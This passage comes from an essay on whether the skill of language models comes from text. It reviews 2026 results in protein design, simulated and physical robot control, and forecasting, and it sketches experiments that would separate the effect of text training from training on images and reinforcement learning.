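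For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built to design proteins, reported a rate of 19%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*, 2026). The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

The 10.9% also depends on three specialized programs besides GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids that have to fold into each shape. Two other programs then filtered out unpromising candidates before anyone made them. Researchers could measure GPT-6.2's contribution by putting shapes from a much simpler source through the same three programs and seeing how many bound.

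In another experiment, the model received a known protein structure and wrote a new amino acid sequence for it. The success rates were 85% for one target and 62% for another. This is a better test of whether the model can choose amino acids, but an easier design problem, because the model didn't have to invent the shape.

A protein's sequence largely determines how it folds, so asking a model to predict a protein's shape from its sequence is a fairly direct test of whether it has learned this causal relation. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on this task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialized program ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. Scores below about 0.5 usually mean that the overall fold is wrong. OpenAI's models evidently encode useful information about which shapes fit together, but they lack a good general rule for how sequences produce shapes.

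### Robot control

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid with a head camera and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

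OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, the most of any language model tested. The next best, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, succeeded in 43 and 41. Nearly half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes came from three tasks that it performed perfectly: the piano, an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart. Some tasks were too hard for every model. The robots got only five dishes into the rack in 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

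Tests on physical robots have given broadly similar results. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports on tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled two-armed robots in 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others. It also improved at pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach and at tilting a tray so that a ball rolled into a bowl.

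General language models now hold the top two places in the rankings behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

The towel task is especially relevant to causal structure. To get the toy, a robot's controller has to predict that the toy will move with the towel, which is the sort of obvious fact that writers rarely state.

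### What this success counts against

A system that only replayed frequent phrases from its training text, as some critics describe language models, should do badly at all three tasks. No text could report Tesla's deliveries for a quarter that hadn't ended, and the most common sentences about dishwashers don't show where the rack is in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed a protein to bind one of the targets by first proposing how the two molecules might interact, then writing and running code to explore shapes that would support that interaction.

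Memorization may still explain some of the related scores. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have seen some of the protein structures in its computer-based benchmarks, because those structures were public. This is less of a worry for new designs that a laboratory had to make and measure.

So the phrase-replay view looks untenable for these systems, but it was never the most serious objection to the world-structure claim. A critic can accept that GPT-6.2 Astra has a good working knowledge of towels and still doubt that this knowledge came from the text distribution. The results are consistent with the idea that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced it, but they are equally consistent with much of the skill having come from somewhere else.

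### Other sources of the same skill

Current systems called language models learn from much more than language. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* explicitly uses "LLM" for agents that grew out of language models but now also handle other kinds of input. A photograph or video can show a toy riding on a towel even if no caption mentions it.

Developers also use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the task involves running code or operating a computer, the model receives the effects of its own actions as input. These actions are interventions in Pearl's sense, so the model is no longer trained only on descriptions of interventions.

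In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Kai Williams (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots emerged alongside big improvements in computer use and 3D modeling. In one demonstration, the model used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with excellent results after five iterations. Better training on images, more practice at computer tasks and more text could all have contributed to this progress, and its timing doesn't show how much each did.

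Protein data make it less clear what counts as text. OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences together with information about their evolution and function. A network can learn to predict these strings of letters just as it predicts English. But the letters record what is in a molecule, regardless of what a writer found surprising or worth mentioning. If GPT-6.2's training data included such sequences, which would not be surprising, then some of its "text" was closer to laboratory measurements than to human testimony.

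The systems also got help during the tests. The forecasting bots searched the news, the protein designs passed through specialized programs, and the robot controllers practiced. This help can matter a lot. In Anthropic's robot tests, models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. After surveying 39 developers of forecasting bots, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone is using a leading model.

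The evidence that would be most useful is also the most ambiguous. Success at pulling a towel would be striking evidence for the world-structure claim if the system had learned from text alone, because writers seldom explain how towels carry things. But a system could learn exactly this from images and practice. Forecasting depends much less on images, but it also requires less knowledge of what would happen if someone intervened.

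### How to isolate the contribution of text

A cleaner experiment would start with a network trained only to predict text, then train a copy of it further on images and with reinforcement learning. Both networks would attempt the same tasks with the same tools and number of tries. For the robot tasks, the simulator could print the position of every object, so that the text-only network wouldn't fail just because it couldn't process images.

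A network trained only to predict text may continue a list of questions instead of answering them, so it would need worked examples in its prompt. Its training text would also have to exclude anything written by models that had received further training with images and practice, because it could otherwise learn from that training indirectly.

If the text-only network did well, this would show that text was enough for that task. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have learned the relevant facts from text but be unable to use them until further training taught it to plan.

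The difference between the two scores would also not show how much of the skill came from text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text-only network succeeds in 20 episodes out of 100, the copy with both kinds of training succeeds in 61, and a third network with only the further training succeeds in 5. Adding the further training to text training then gains 41 successes, and adding text training to the further training gains 56. These gains total 97, more than the 61 successes of the network with both, because each kind of training makes the other more useful. Separating the effects of images and reinforcement learning would require more versions of the network.

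Some existing comparisons come part of the way. In its spring tournament, Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots, which all used the same prompt. Scores here are relative to the other bots, with higher scores better:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 |

The margins of error overlap, so the results only suggest an improvement from reasoning. More importantly, the comparison changes how much a model reasons before it answers, not what it learned from. Both versions of each model had already had the further training, and both received news summaries.

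Xu and colleagues compared word ratings from models trained with and without images, but those models also differed in other ways, and rating a word is a different task from predicting the effect of an action.

Chinchilla, the text-only model that experimented successfully in Lampinen and colleagues' study, is better evidence that text can be enough for a task that involves acting. But it only had to find out which property of an object mattered, a much simpler task than unfolding a T-shirt.
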